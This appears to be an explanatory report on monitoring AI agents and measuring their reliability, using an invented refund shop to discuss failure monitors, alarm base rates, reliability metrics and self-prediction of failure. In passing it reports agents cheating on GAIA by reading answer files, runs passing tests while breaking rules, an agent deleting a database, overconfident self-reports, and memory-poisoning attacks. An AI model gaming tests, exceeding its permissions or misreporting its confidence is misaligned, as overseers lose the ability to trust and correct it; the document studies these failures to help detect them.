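Claude also judged which kinds of check could have reached the affected part of the system and detected each error. A run can count under several kinds of check. The refund shop examples are invented.

| Check | In the refund shop | Failed runs within reach |
|---|---|---|
| An independent judge reads the evidence the agent ignored | Another model compares the planned refund with the order record | 74% |
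| The terms of the task are fixed at the start | The refund may cover only the item in the complaint | 67% |
| The software confirms a belief before the agent acts on it | It looks up the refund status again before a payment | 43% |
| A rule ends stalled runs | An employee takes over after three identical lookups | 40% |
| Every stored fact needs a source | The agent can't record a warranty without naming the document | 38% |

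Nobody reran the agents with these checks in place, so the percentages are judgements about what might have helped. Restoring the agent to its state before the error would have been enough in only 35 runs. In 56 runs, the problem was in the plan, the task description or the rule for stopping, so a restored agent would have repeated the error.

To turn a row of its worksheet into a check, the shop has to decide which data would reveal the failure, when to look at them and what to do next. For example, just before paying a refund, it could compare the amount with the item's price. AgentRx uses similar constraints but evaluates them only after a run has failed.

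Some useful rules don't depend on a particular product or policy. Huang and colleagues tested one on customer-service runs, which says that after an agent changes something, it must read a record before changing anything else. They compared points in the runs that their monitor otherwise treated as alike. The estimated risk of failure within three steps was 30.8% where the agent had broken the rule, and 9.8% where it had kept the rule and was free to make another change. This doesn't prove that the rule prevents failures, since agents may break it mostly when a run is already going wrong.

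### Runs that report success

Error logs don't help catch silent failures, in which the system reports success or nothing unusual even though the result is wrong. Liu (2026) points out in *Silent Failure in LLM Agent Systems* that the failing part reports that it is working, so people discover the problem only through a later bad result or an audit.

Liu's larger claim, that such failures are inevitable in agents without strict outside controls, is much less convincing. Liu argues that the failures can't be programming mistakes because they recur under identical conditions, but ordinary bugs do too. The paper comes from a technology company and promotes its own remedy.

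Wang and colleagues found a better-documented case by searching the raw logs of all 184 Who&When runs with a simple program. In 26 of the 58 Magentic-One runs, the model provider's content filter blocked a request and stopped the orchestrating agent. In 25 of these, the experiment's software then printed a final answer that no agent had written. For 21 of the 25, the Who&When label assigns the failure to an agent other than the orchestrator. That agent may well have made a real mistake earlier, but the label leaves out the event that ended the run. Methods such as ReCast and AgentScope were scored on this set of runs.

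A run can also pass its test while breaking the rules. Huang and colleagues checked 359 simulated retail runs against five requirements, including one that refunds go only to the original payment method or the customer's gift card. Of the 265 runs that passed, 21 violated at least one requirement, and six of these involved the destination of a refund. In five of the 21, the simulated shop's software hadn't rejected anything either.

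### PrefixGuard: a warning from part of a trace

PrefixGuard estimates the risk of failure from the part of the trace recorded so far. It learns from past runs and their final results, so nobody has to mark the step where each run went wrong.

Software puts every step into a fixed format with fields for the action, the tool, its arguments and the result, then turns the text into numbers based on the words it contains. A small neural network sorts the steps into 16 or 32 kinds of event. Training forms these kinds because they help to predict failure, and they have no names or predefined meanings. A second network processes the events in order and updates the estimated risk of failure after each step. The monitor doesn't call a language model during the run, so it is cheap to operate.

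The prediction depends on a horizon, *H*. For step *t* of a run with *T* steps, the training label is

label = 1 if the run failed and *T* − *t* ≤ *H*; otherwise 0

With a horizon of 3, step 5 of a failed 20-step run is labeled 0, even if the agent has already made its fatal mistake, because the run doesn't end within the next 3 steps. With an unlimited horizon, every step of a failed run is labeled 1.

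PrefixGuard raises an alarm when the risk reaches a threshold. Huang and colleagues used successful runs to set the threshold, aiming for false alarms in at most 10% of them. In one failed test run, a customer couldn't send picture messages, and the agent kept repeating repairs without changing the phone's network mode. The alarm came at step 13, seven steps before the agent handed over the unsolved case. In a successful run of the same task, the agent switched the network mode and the messages worked again.

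The results below come from four tests. The last column shows how much of the run remained at the first alarm, averaged over all failed runs, with missed failures counted as zero.

| Test | Horizon | Failed runs detected | False alarms in successful runs | Run remaining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebArena (websites) | 3 steps | 51% | 7% | 4% |
| | Unlimited | 66% | 9% | 40% |
| τ²-Bench (customer service) | 3 steps | 99.7% | 12% | 17% |
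| | Unlimited | 88% | 11% | 55% |
| SkillsBench (varied tasks) | 3 steps | 74% | 9% | 6% |
| | Unlimited | 70% | 10% | 56% |
| TerminalBench (command line) | 3 steps | 96% | 10% | 22% |
| | Unlimited | 88% | 11% | 62% |

Huang and colleagues also compared PrefixGuard with four simpler methods at 24 combinations of test and horizon, and PrefixGuard was the best at ranking risky moments above safe ones in all 24. Detection rates alone would give a different impression because they don't measure how late a warning comes. One statistical method caught every failure on three of the tests, but on average only 4% to 8% of the run was left by then.

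DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a language model that had not been trained for the task, did much worse at predicting whether a run would fail within three steps. Its ranking was close to chance on SkillsBench and TerminalBench. But the answer depends partly on when the run will end, which is hard to tell from the work done so far, so the model may still have been able to detect an agent in trouble.

Every task in the test data also appeared in the training data, so PrefixGuard's seemingly impressive early warnings with an unlimited horizon may come partly from having learned which tasks are hard. It could then raise an alarm before the agent has done anything wrong. Huang and colleagues note that they haven't measured its performance on unseen tasks or agents. They also didn't test whether anyone could have used the warnings to save a run.

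An alarm is less useful if nobody can find the reason for it. In the review of 500 failed runs, 147 traces (29%) didn't contain enough evidence for the reviewers to assess what had happened. SkillsBench accounted for 87 of these.

### Sentry: repair during the run

*Sentry* (Ji, Lu and colleagues, 2026) pairs failure warnings with repairs. At each step, it first checks whether the agent's action has a valid form and, if not, makes the agent rewrite it. If the form is valid, a language model checks the last five rounds of reasoning, action and result for two kinds of failure. In a progress failure, the agent repeats itself or gets stuck. In a reasoning and grounding failure, it makes unsupported claims or acts against its own reasoning.

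When the model finds such a failure, it records the type, some more specific labels and the evidence. Sentry uses these to retrieve up to five lessons from a playbook of earlier recoveries and adds them to the agent's conversation. If the refund agent kept looking up the same order, for example, Sentry might retrieve a lesson about asking the customer for missing details. The agent continues with its original task. After ten more rounds, the model judges whether the agent has recovered, without seeing the test score. Sentry stores a new lesson only after this judgment.

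Ji and colleagues tested Sentry on a small model, Qwen3.5-9B, which served both as the agent and as the monitor.

| Test | No monitor | Best of four other monitors | Sentry |
|---|---|---|---|
| WebShop (average reward, up to 1) | 0.170 | 0.264 | 0.468 |
| AppWorld (checks passed) | 25.6% | 27.6% | 38.5% |
| SWE-bench Lite (software problems solved) | 20% | 24% | 30% |
| Mind2Web Replay (steps completed) | 42.0% | 68.7% | 73.6% |

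Sentry used 54% more tokens (the units of text that model providers charge for) than the agent alone. It added 46 seconds per task on Mind2Web Replay and 7 on WebShop but saved 46 on AppWorld and 32 on SWE-bench Lite, probably because the agent spent less time repeating itself.

The gains on Mind2Web Replay may not carry over to a shop, because the test rejects every wrong action and flags it to the agent, whereas a payment service would accept a wrong refund. Ji and colleagues also found large gains on two of the tests with a bigger model, GPT-OSS-120B. But neither this model nor the smaller one is close to the strongest models of 2026, which may make fewer of the mistakes that Sentry repairs.

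A more direct test of the repairs started from 200 points where Sentry had intervened because of a progress or reasoning failure. From each point, the agent continued once with Sentry's guidance and once without it. It recovered in 60.5% of cases with guidance and 33.5% without, according to Sentry's own verifier, which agreed with human annotators 82% of the time. In the compounding model, this difference would raise the success rate of a 20-step run from 51% to 67%. The effect on final scores was more modest, with the guided run scoring higher in 74 pairs, lower in 25, and the same in 101.

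Interventions can also do harm. When Ji and colleagues made Sentry give guidance at every scheduled check, whether or not it had found a failure, the WebShop reward fell to 0.136, below the 0.170 the agent earned on its own. A shopping task with AgentGuard, a competing monitor, shows how this can happen. One of AgentGuard's fixed rules warns the agent when its actions don't change the page. The agent had correctly selected product options, which left the page unchanged. After the warning, it went elsewhere and bought the item without those options.

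Even accurate lessons can distract the agent when they don't apply. With the playbook frozen, the agent earned a reward of 0.364 on WebShop when it saw lessons only after a failure. Keeping the whole playbook in its instructions as well lowered the reward to 0.296. The refund shop should therefore be cautious about pasting its list of failure modes into the agent's prompt.

### LumiMAS: learning from normal runs

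*LumiMAS* (Solomon, Yerushalmi Levi and colleagues, 2025), an earlier monitor for multi-agent systems, needs no examples of failure for its main training. It trains a network to compress and reconstruct records of normal runs, using more than 2,000 for each application. The network reconstructs familiar behaviour well and unusual behaviour badly, so a large reconstruction error triggers an alarm. One version uses measurements such as running time and the number of tool calls, another uses the meaning of the agents' messages, and a third combines both.

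The combined version detected 76.8% of failures on average and raised false alarms in 26.7% of normal runs. It took less than a tenth of a second per decision, while the fastest alternative based on a language model took over eight seconds. Results varied widely by type of attack. LumiMAS caught 94% of attacks in which a malicious website sent the agents from link to link, with false alarms in 6% of normal runs. When the attack put false information in the agents' memory, it caught 61% and raised false alarms in 65% of normal runs, which is worse than guessing. The attacked runs probably looked mostly normal apart from the wrong facts.

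Solomon and colleagues say that LumiMAS doesn't explicitly model verification failures, one of MAST's three categories. Its baseline for normal behavior can also become outdated, and replacing a tool may require retraining.

### 170 alarms, 80 of them right

Suppose the shop's agent handles 1,000 runs and 100 of them fail. A monitor catches 80% of the failures and raises a false alarm in 10% of the successful runs.

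| | Alarm | No alarm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failed runs | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| Successful runs | 90 | 810 | 900 |
| Total | 170 | 830 | 1,000 |

The monitor raises 170 alarms, and only 80 of them (47%) are right. Successful runs outnumber failed ones nine to one, so even a low false-alarm rate produces many false alarms. If the agent improves until only 20 runs fail, the same monitor raises 114 alarms, of which 16 (14%) are right.

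Published results can look better than they would in practice because tests contain far more failures than most shops would tolerate. On τ²-Bench, about a third of the runs fail, and roughly 80% of PrefixGuard's alarms with an unlimited horizon are correct. With the same detection and false-alarm rates, only 47% would be correct in a shop where one run in ten fails. Half of the runs in LumiMAS's test sets were failures. At its average detection and false-alarm rates, LumiMAS would raise 317 alarms in the same shop, and 77 of them (24%) would be correct.

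Too many false alarms lead to alert fatigue, in which people stop taking alarms seriously. Lin and Zhang list both alert fatigue and silent failure as typical problems of monitoring. The calculation assumes that an employee examines all 170 cases equally carefully. If she starts approving them after a glance, the monitor may still detect 80 failures while the shop prevents far fewer.

An automatic second check can reduce the number of false alarms. If it dismissed 80% of the false alarms and 10% of the correct ones, employees would see 90 cases, of which 72 (80%) would be real failures. Missed failures would rise from 20 to 28. LumiMAS has a similar second stage, in which a language model reads the suspicious log and can label it harmless. This cut false alarms by about 60% on average.

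The shop can also require more evidence for responses that could do more harm. Rereading an order record takes almost no effort, so even a weak alarm can justify it. Stopping a run or sending the agent new guidance should require stronger evidence, since a needless intervention can turn a good run into a bad one.

### A warning before the payment

PrefixGuard's lead time is the part of the run that remains after the first alarm, but the shop cares about how much time remains before the agent does something hard to undo. In the earlier 12-step example, the agent misreads the price at step 4 and pays at step 7. An alarm at step 8 would leave a third of the run but come too late to stop the payment. An alarm at step 6 would be in time if the orchestrator waits for an answer before paying.

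Choosing a horizon involves a similar compromise. On τ²-Bench, a three-step horizon caught almost every failure, but with only 17% of the run left on average. An unlimited horizon left 55% of the run but missed 12% of the failures. On WebArena, where runs average about nine steps, the short horizon left only 4%, which means that most alarms came at the last moment or not at all.

A fixed check is better for payments because it runs at the right moment whatever the estimated risk. A predictive alarm is more useful for problems that build up slowly, such as an agent that keeps questioning a customer without getting closer to a refund. In Wang and colleagues' data, the median distance between the error and the visible failure was 5.5 steps, which suggests that there is often time to act. But in 92 of their 95 runs, the agents did nothing that affected a shared or outside system, so the data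 offer little evidence about errors that lead to payments.

### Failures missing from the list

Sentry's categories are broader than a fixed check, but they still focus it on invalid actions, stalled work and poor reasoning. In the PrefixGuard review, 129 of the 500 failed traces showed only problems outside the five patterns the reviewers were counting. Wang and colleagues accidentally discovered the answers printed by the experiment's software after seeing the same ending in trace after trace, and then added a field for this to their scheme.

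LumiMAS and PrefixGuard don't need a complete list of failure modes, but they can still miss failures. LumiMAS can detect an unknown failure only if the run looks unusual, and a refund based on a misread price may take the same time and use the same wording as a correct one. PrefixGuard is trained on the final results of old runs, so if the shop has recorded a wrong refund as a success, the monitor learns to treat such runs as safe.

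The shop therefore also needs to examine runs that triggered no alarm. In the example, 20 of these 830 runs failed. A random sample of 50 would have about a 70% chance of including at least one failure, and a sample of 115 would have about a 95% chance. The reviewer should compare each refund with the order and the bank record, not just read the agent's message to the customer.

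## Measuring reliability beyond the success rate

Checking a random sample of runs gives the shop a success rate, but two agents with the same rate can fail in very different ways. Suppose both succeed on 80% of attempts. Agent A always solves the same 80% of tasks and always fails the rest, which are orders with several items. Agent B solves each task 80% of the time, whatever the order contains.

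Two measures distinguish these agents. If *p* is an agent's chance of success on a task and its attempts are independent, then

pass@k = average over all tasks of 1 − (1 − *p*)ᵏ

pass^k = average over all tasks of *p*ᵏ

The first is the chance that at least one of *k* attempts succeeds, and the second is the chance that all of them do.

| | Success rate | pass@5 | pass^5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent A | 80% | 80% | 80% |
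| Agent B | 80% | 99.97% | 33% |

pass@k makes sense when something can pick out the successful attempt, as a set of tests can for a computer program. The shop can't pay a customer five times and keep the correct payment, so pass^k is more relevant to it. Agent A is also easier to manage, because the shop can send orders with several items to an employee. Agent B's failures follow no such rule.

### Twelve metrics

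*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) proposes twelve metrics for how an agent fails. The Princeton researchers group them under four dimensions that recur in aviation, nuclear power and other safety-critical fields. All scores run from 0 to 1, and higher is better.

| Dimension | Metric | Calculation |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Outcome | Average of (2*p* − 1)² over all tasks, where *p* is the observed success rate on a task |
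| | Mix of actions | Similarity between runs in how often each type of action occurs |
| | Order of actions | 1 minus the share of steps to edit to turn one run's sequence into another's |
| | Resources | Falls as cost, time and number of calls vary more between runs |
| Robustness | Faults | Success rate with tool faults / normal success rate, at most 1 |
| | Environment | The same ratio with changed data formats and tool interfaces |
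| | Prompt | The same ratio with reworded instructions |
| Predictability | Calibration | 1 minus the average gap between stated confidence and success rate |
| | Discrimination | Share of success–failure pairs in which the success had the higher confidence |
| | Brier score | 1 minus the average of (confidence − outcome)², where the outcome is 1 or 0 |
| Safety | Compliance | Share of runs that break no rule |
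| | Harm | 1 minus the average severity in runs that break a rule |

With five runs, a task scores 1 for outcome consistency if the agent always succeeds or always fails, 0.36 if one run differs from the other four, and 0.04 if the split is three to two. An earlier version of the formula mistakenly gave every mixed result a 0. *New Paper*, Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan's summary of the preprint, used that version, so the range of 30% to 75% it reported is too low.

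The metrics for the mix and the sequence of actions can differ a lot. Suppose the refund agent looks up the order, checks the policy, pays and replies in one run, but checks the policy before looking up the order in a second run. The mix of actions is identical, but two of the four steps are out of place, so the sequence score is only 0.5.

Rabanser and colleagues calculate the overall reliability score as the average of consistency, robustness and predictability, using only the Brier score to measure predictability. They report safety separately because an average could hide a rare catastrophe.

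They describe this as a provisional way to measure reliability, because the classical engineering definition requires a known range of tasks and an agreed definition of failure, and neither exists yet for agents.

### The tests and the scores

The study covers 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between March 2024 and May 2026. The newest are Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, so the results don't include the flagship models of autumn 2026.

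The researchers tested the agents on two benchmarks. They used the 165 questions in GAIA's validation set, which require web searches, files or code. They also used 26 of τ-bench's airline tasks, which simulate customer service and let the agent change bookings and issue refunds.

According to the paper, each agent attempted every task five times under the same conditions. Where a model allowed it, the researchers turned off random sampling, so any remaining variation came from sources such as rounding and server load. They then had GPT-4o reword each task five times in the style of a hurried user, with typos and abbreviations. In other runs, they injected timeouts and server errors or changed the format of the data, for example from 14:00 to 2:00 PM. After finishing a task, the agent rated its confidence from 0 to 100. GPT-4o also checked the traces for broken rules.

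The current scores are in the Holistic Agent Leaderboard's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, which the same group maintains. The table gives averages over both benchmarks. The two Claude Opus rows are inferred from the paper's description of how well each model is calibrated.

| Model | Success rate | Overall reliability | Outcome consistency | Prompt robustness | Calibration | Discrimination |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
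| Claude 3 Haiku (2024) | 16.7% | 0.69 | 0.80 | 0.83 | 0.36 | 0.57 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (2025) | 74.6% | 0.87 | 0.83 | 0.84 | 0.93 | 0.75 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (2026) | 79.1% | 0.84 | 0.81 | 0.85 | 0.81 | 0.65 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 (2026) | 79.0% | 0.86 | 0.87 | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.66 |
| GPT-5.5 (2026) | 71.1% | 0.84 | 0.71 | 0.95 | 0.89 | 0.74 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash (2026) | 80.0% | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.54 |

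Rabanser and colleagues conclude that reliability has improved much less than accuracy, their term for the success rate. Results for the newest models support this. On GAIA, Claude Opus 4.7 answers more questions correctly than Claude Opus 4.5 (73.3% against 68.5%) but has a slightly lower reliability score (0.84 against 0.85), according to Holistic Agent Leaderboard's *Benchmark*. All 15 agents are also better at repeating the same mix of actions than at repeating their order. The order matters for refunds because an agent needs to check the policy before it makes the payment.

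### Five tasks that could go either way

The Holistic Agent Leaderboard's *GPT-5.2 on τ-bench (airline, clean)* and *GPT-5.5 on τ-bench (airline, clean)* report scores to three decimal places, precise enough to work out roughly what happened on the 26 tasks. The scores are consistent with three runs per task rather than the five the paper describes.

| | GPT-5.2 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Successful runs | 47 of 78 | 62 of 78 |
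| Tasks solved in all three runs | 12 or 13 | 18 or 19 |
| Tasks solved in one or two runs | 6 | 5 |
| Tasks never solved | 7 or 8 | 2 or 3 |

GPT-5.5 has a success rate of 79.5%. It solved about 70% of the tasks every time (its observed pass^3) and about 90% at least once (its observed pass@3). It reliably solved about six more tasks than GPT-5.2, but its results varied on almost as many tasks as GPT-5.2's did. This is the pattern Rabanser and colleagues describe, although a difference of one task in 26 is too small to show whether consistency has improved.

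### Confidence that can't pick out a failure

Suppose two agents both succeed on 70% of tasks. One states 70% confidence every time, and the other states 95% when it is right and 30% when it is wrong.

| | Always states 70% | States 95% or 30% |
|---|---|---|
| Calibration | 1.00 | 0.88 |
| Discrimination | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| Brier score | 0.79 | 0.97 |

The second agent is slightly worse calibrated, because its ratings should have been 100% and 0%. But the shop could catch all the failures by sending every refund rated below 50% to an employee, while the first agent's ratings don't help it find any. Chance would give a discrimination score of 0.5, with ties counted as half.

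Calibration has generally improved in recent models, while discrimination has improved on τ-bench but not on GAIA. Between Gemini 2.5 Flash and Gemini 3.5 Flash, for example, GAIA accuracy rose from 46.7% to 79.2%, according to Holistic Agent Leaderboard's *Provider*. Calibration rose from 0.63 to 0.79, but discrimination fell from 0.77 to 0.57. One possible reason is that the newer model solves the tasks on which the older one had low confidence, so its remaining failures are harder to recognise.

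The evidence on τ-bench is limited. GPT-5.5 scores 0.72 for discrimination there, but it failed only 16 runs, several of them on the same tasks.

A reviewer on PREreview, a site for open reviews of preprints, objects that the question's wording can affect the confidence a model reports. Rabanser and colleagues reply in the paper that most users of commercial models have no practical alternative to asking, since they can't see the model's internal probabilities. That justifies testing self-reports, but different wording might have produced different scores. The agents also rated their confidence only after finishing, when a refund would already have gone out. In other studies, models predict before starting whether they will succeed.

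### Rewording against technical faults

The 15 agents have an average robustness score of 0.97 for faults, 0.95 for changed data formats and 0.86 for reworded instructions. Rewording hurt every agent's performance more than faults did. Rabanser and colleagues find this counterintuitive, since a server error seems more serious than a typo.

The two tests are not equally demanding, though. The test software introduces a fault into 20% of tool calls, but in the published pseudocode it then retries the call itself up to three times, with a 30%, 50% and 70% chance of success. The share of calls that end in a fault the agent has to deal with is therefore

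0.20 × 0.70 × 0.50 × 0.30 = 0.021

or about 2%. In a run with ten calls, the agent has roughly a one in five chance of seeing even one such fault. Rewording changes every task. The scores don't show that agents would cope well if the shop's payment service were down for an hour.

Some rewordings also change the task. One of the paper's examples asks for the population of the capital of the country where the Eiffel Tower stands. A reworded version asks about Paris, which removes a step. GPT-4o was instructed to keep all the information, but the only filter the paper describes removes very short versions. If a longer version left out a detail needed to answer the question, the failure would still count against the agent.

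An agent may be more sensitive to changed data formats than to rewording. On τ-bench, GPT-5.5 lost 8% of its successes when data formats changed but none from rewording. The shop should test both, because customers will phrase their requests differently and a developer may rename a field.

### Wrong charges and refunds

Recent models break fewer rules on τ-bench than older ones, but the most common violation is still a wrong amount, such as a refund larger than what the customer paid. The refund agent made the same mistake with the headphones.

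Greater accuracy doesn't guarantee fewer violations. GPT-5.5 broke a rule in 5 of its 78 runs and GPT-5.2 in 4. The paper describes most violations as low to moderate in severity, but GPT-5.5's harm score is only 0.40. The study counts a low-severity violation as 0.25, a medium one as 0.5 and a high one as 1, so one or two of the five runs must have contained a high-severity violation. Readers couldn't infer this from the combined safety score of 0.96.

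GPT-4o, a model from 2024, makes these judgements. The PREreview reviewer points out that nobody has established how reliably it judges harm. Rabanser and colleagues list this as a limitation and plan to add human validation.

### How much of the gap comes from the metrics

An agent can score well on reliability by failing consistently. Holistic Agent Leaderboard's *Claude 3 Haiku on τ-bench (airline, clean)* reports a success rate of 20.5% and an overall reliability of 0.70. The model gets the same result on most tasks, usually a failure, and its success rate is already so low that it can't drop much when conditions change. It also broke a rule in 50 of 78 runs, but the overall reliability score doesn't include rule violations.

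Reliability has less room to rise than accuracy because even a weak agent scores near 0.7, so comparing how far each is from perfect is fairer. Between Claude 3 Haiku and Claude Opus 4.5, the failure rate fell from 83% to 25%, a drop of 70%. The gap between the reliability score and 1 fell from 0.31 to 0.13, a drop of 58%. By this measure, reliability still improved less than accuracy, but the difference is much smaller than in the raw scores.

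Rabanser and colleagues present the metrics as independent of accuracy, which is only partly true. If an agent's average success rate is *a*, its outcome consistency can't be lower than (2*a* − 1)². This minimum is 0 at a success rate of 50% and 0.64 at 90%. It therefore fell as models' accuracy rose from about 15% to 50%, and it rises again as accuracy improves further.

The Brier score also depends on accuracy. An agent that always stated its average success rate *a* as its confidence would score 1 − *a*(1 − *a*), without knowing anything about individual tasks. On τ-bench, this would be 0.76 at GPT-5.2's accuracy and 0.84 at GPT-5.5's, while the models actually scored 0.69 and 0.84. GPT-5.5 is clearly less overconfident than GPT-5.2, but it scores hardly better than it would by stating the same confidence for every task.

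The overall score also depends on how the metrics are weighted. The PREreview reviewer criticises the default of equal weights, because a bank would care more about harm than about varying costs. Rabanser and colleagues reply that users can change the weights or leave out a metric. For instance, a writing assistant shouldn't produce the same story every time, so its users might give consistency less weight. This flexibility is sensible, but it gives a ranking by overall score little authority. Gemini 3.5 Flash currently ranks third of the 15 agents. If consistency counted only outcomes, it would be slightly ahead of both Claude Opus models, and if discrimination replaced the Brier score, it would fall to about eighth.

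In their summary, Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan give further reasons why they could be wrong. If the trend continued in a straight line, agents would be fully reliable within three years. They doubt the trend will stay linear, because they expect going from 99% to 99.9% to be about as hard as going from 90% to 99%.

A more basic objection is that a capable enough model wouldn't need separate reliability tests. The paper agrees that a model that never fails is also consistent, but argues that high-stakes autonomous work would require a success rate of 99.9% to 99.999% before the pattern of failures stopped mattering. Confirming even 99.9% would take about 3,000 runs without a failure, far more than the study gave any agent under normal conditions.

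### Wrong answer keys and leaked answers

The study uses only 26 of the 50 airline tasks in τ-bench because other researchers had found errors in the other 24, including wrong answer keys. In an earlier edition of the results, Holistic Agent Leaderboard's *GPT-5.2 (xhigh) on τ-bench (airline, original)* gives a success rate of 51.6% and a calibration of 0.68 on all 50 tasks. Its *GPT-5.2 (xhigh) on τ-bench (airline, clean)* gives 67.7% and 0.81 on the 26 verified tasks. If the answer key is wrong, an agent that solves a task and says so is marked as failing and looks overconfident. The removed tasks may also have been harder, so the errors may not explain the whole difference.

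The agents could cheat on GAIA because the answers were in a file they could open and the file paths included the benchmark's name. Some agents went directly to websites that hosted the solutions. The researchers closed these loopholes for the final version. They also fixed a fault that had made the agents fail every task with an Excel spreadsheet, since those failures would otherwise have looked like a weakness of the models.

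The study used only two benchmarks, which is a small sample, and only one agent program for each. GPT-5.5 scores 0.89 for reliability on τ-bench and 0.79 on GAIA, according to the Holistic Agent Leaderboard. That gap is larger than the gap between the first and eighth agents in the combined ranking, so the shop would learn more from testing an agent on the shop's own complaints than from the agent's rank.

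### The size of a problem and its kind

Reliability metrics measure how large a problem is, but a failure taxonomy is needed to identify what kind it is. If the refund agent scores 0.85 for prompt robustness, rewording the prompt reduces its successes by 15%. The score doesn't show whether the agent then misreads the order, invents a rule or pays without approval. Most of the prevalence studies have the opposite weakness, because they examine only failed runs and so can't measure how often an agent fails.

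Rabanser and colleagues match public incidents to their metrics and argue that testing could have exposed the weaknesses before release. For the database that Replit's agent deleted, they suggest checking whether the agent still obeys a prohibition when someone rewords it. That test would have been useful, but nobody ran the metrics on that system, and a low score would have helped only if someone had also looked at what the agent did in the failed runs.

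They also call for taxonomies that separate errors a retry can fix from persistent blind spots. Repeated runs make this possible. Suppose the shop replays 100 old complaints five times each in a test copy of its systems, and 60 of the 500 runs fail:

| Complaints | Failed runs | AgentRx label | Repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 that fail every time | 40 | Misinterpretation of tool output | Rename the "amount" field |
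| 20 that fail once | 20 | Under-specified user intent | Require the agent to ask which order the customer means |
| 72 that never fail | 0 | – | – |

The success rate is 88%, pass@5 (at least one success in five runs) is 92%, and pass^5 (success in all five) is 72%. A retry might fix the 20 complaints that fail only occasionally, provided the agent hasn't already paid, but it would not help with the eight that fail every time.

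The shop can also use these runs to replace some of the guesses in its worksheet. It can base the occurrence rating on the 8% of runs that involve misreading, and the severity rating on the sums wrongly paid. If the agent states 95% confidence in the misread refunds, the detection rating should stay high, because no confidence threshold would send those cases to an employee.

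## Whether a model can tell when it is likely to fail

A confidence threshold helps the shop only if the agent's confidence drops in the cases it is likely to get wrong. This involves four abilities that are easy to confuse. The refund agent could judge finished work, such as a payment call it has just written. It could predict before starting whether it will settle the complaint correctly. It could revise that prediction during the run, for example when the order turns out to contain several items. It could also act on a low estimate by declining the case or asking the customer a question. An agent can have any of the first three without the fourth.

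### From single questions to long runs

Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, tested the first two abilities using questions. For the first, they had a model propose an answer and then estimate the probability that it was correct. The estimates were encouraging, and they improved when the model could look at several of its own answers before judging one. For the second, they trained models to predict, without seeing a proposed answer, whether they knew the answer to a question. This ability partly carried over to new kinds of task, but the predictions were poorly calibrated there.

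An agent's run is much longer than an answer, so it is probably harder to predict. *Looking Inward* (2024) trained models to predict properties of their own responses, and the properties they failed to predict tended to involve long responses. One possible explanation is that a model makes these predictions by simulating its response internally, which it can do only for short responses. *The Self-Execution Benchmark* (Ezra, Weizman and Azaria, 2025) found that models were generally poor at predicting even whether a question would be difficult for them, and that larger models were not consistently better.

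### Where the confidence figure comes from

The simplest way to get a model's confidence is to ask for it, but the reply may be a default answer that hardly depends on the task. Hathidara (2026), in *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, asked a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, for its confidence at the first step of 64 tasks. With random sampling turned off, it answered 50% every time.

Software can instead read the probability that the model gave to each token it wrote. These probabilities measure how likely the model was to choose that wording, so they can be high even when the action is wrong. An agent that copies "120" from the "amount" field may give those digits a probability near 1 even when copying that number is the wrong action. Training can also make token probabilities worse at predicting success. In Hathidara's experiments, they at first predicted success better than stated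 confidence did. After the model was trained on recorded runs, they did worse than chance in two of three environments, because the model now gave its tokens higher probabilities in general, and especially at steps in runs that failed.

A third method is to have the model answer the same question several times and count how often the answers agree. This catches random slips but misses systematic errors, since an agent that misreads every order with several items will give the same wrong answer each time.

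The fourth method uses a probe, a small classifier trained on the model's internal activations in past runs to predict whether a run will succeed. *Do Agents Know When They Succeed?* (Mammen, Joswin and Medicherla, 2026) compared probes with other signals on three small open models and three kinds of programming task. The averages below are over the nine combinations of model and task, and 0.5 is chance.

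| What the predictor reads | Mean discrimination | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Token probabilities | 0.55 | 0.45–0.70 |
| Changes in token probabilities over the run | 0.70 | 0.58–0.80 |
| Changes in internal activations over the run | 0.70 | 0.62–0.79 |
| Internal activations at the end of each action | 0.76 | 0.65–0.84 |

Activations at the moment of action were the best signal overall, but tracking token probabilities through the run did as well as the other activation-based method. Mammen and colleagues trained and tested each probe on the same kind of task, so a probe trained on database queries might not work on refunds.

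A probe can also detect a problem without predicting its consequences. *The Knowing-Saying Gap* (2026) secretly corrupted earlier steps in chains of arithmetic. Probes detected the corruption where the model's stated confidence did not reflect it, but their success did not extend to predicting which chains would fail. A probe is also part of the monitoring system rather than the model. It can show that information is present in the model, but the model may not use that information.

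### Agents that predict their own success

*Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (Kaddour, Patel and colleagues, 2026) tested self-prediction on 100 tasks from SWE-bench Pro, which requires changes to several files of real software. Three models attempted the tasks, and a second copy of each estimated the chance of success. The second copy could read the code but not run it. It saw either the task and the existing code alone, part of the run, or the finished patch (the proposed change to the code). In one version, it was prompted to look for bugs before giving an estimate.

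| | GPT-5.2-Codex | Gemini 3 Pro | Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actual success rate | 35% | 22% | 27% |
| Predicted a quarter of the way through | 67% | 87% | 58% |
| Predicted three quarters of the way through | 47% | 67% | 17% |
| Predicted after reviewing the patch | 73% | 77% | 61% |
| Discrimination before the start | 0.62 | 0.53 | 0.64 |
| Discrimination three quarters of the way through | 0.53 | 0.64 | 0.52 |
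| Discrimination after reviewing the patch | 0.58 | 0.51 | 0.55 |
| Discrimination after looking for bugs | 0.55 | 0.57 | 0.64 |

All three models greatly overestimated their success when they reviewed the patch. Before starting, Gemini 3 Pro predicted a 99% chance of success on average, so it could mark almost no tasks as difficult. Cross-checking predictions between models from different companies wouldn't have helped. Before starting, all three agreed in 87% of cases on whether a task would succeed, but only 13% of these shared predictions were right.

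Surprisingly, each model discriminated between success and failure slightly better before starting than after seeing the patch. In one case, the model gave itself a 45% chance of success because it might not find the name of a browser setting. After reading a plausible patch, it raised the figure to 82%, but the patch failed. Seeing a neat solution may have distracted it from the difficulty. But with only 100 tasks, the differences could be due to chance. The 95% interval for GPT-5.2-Codex's discrimination score before starting runs from 0.50 to 0.75.

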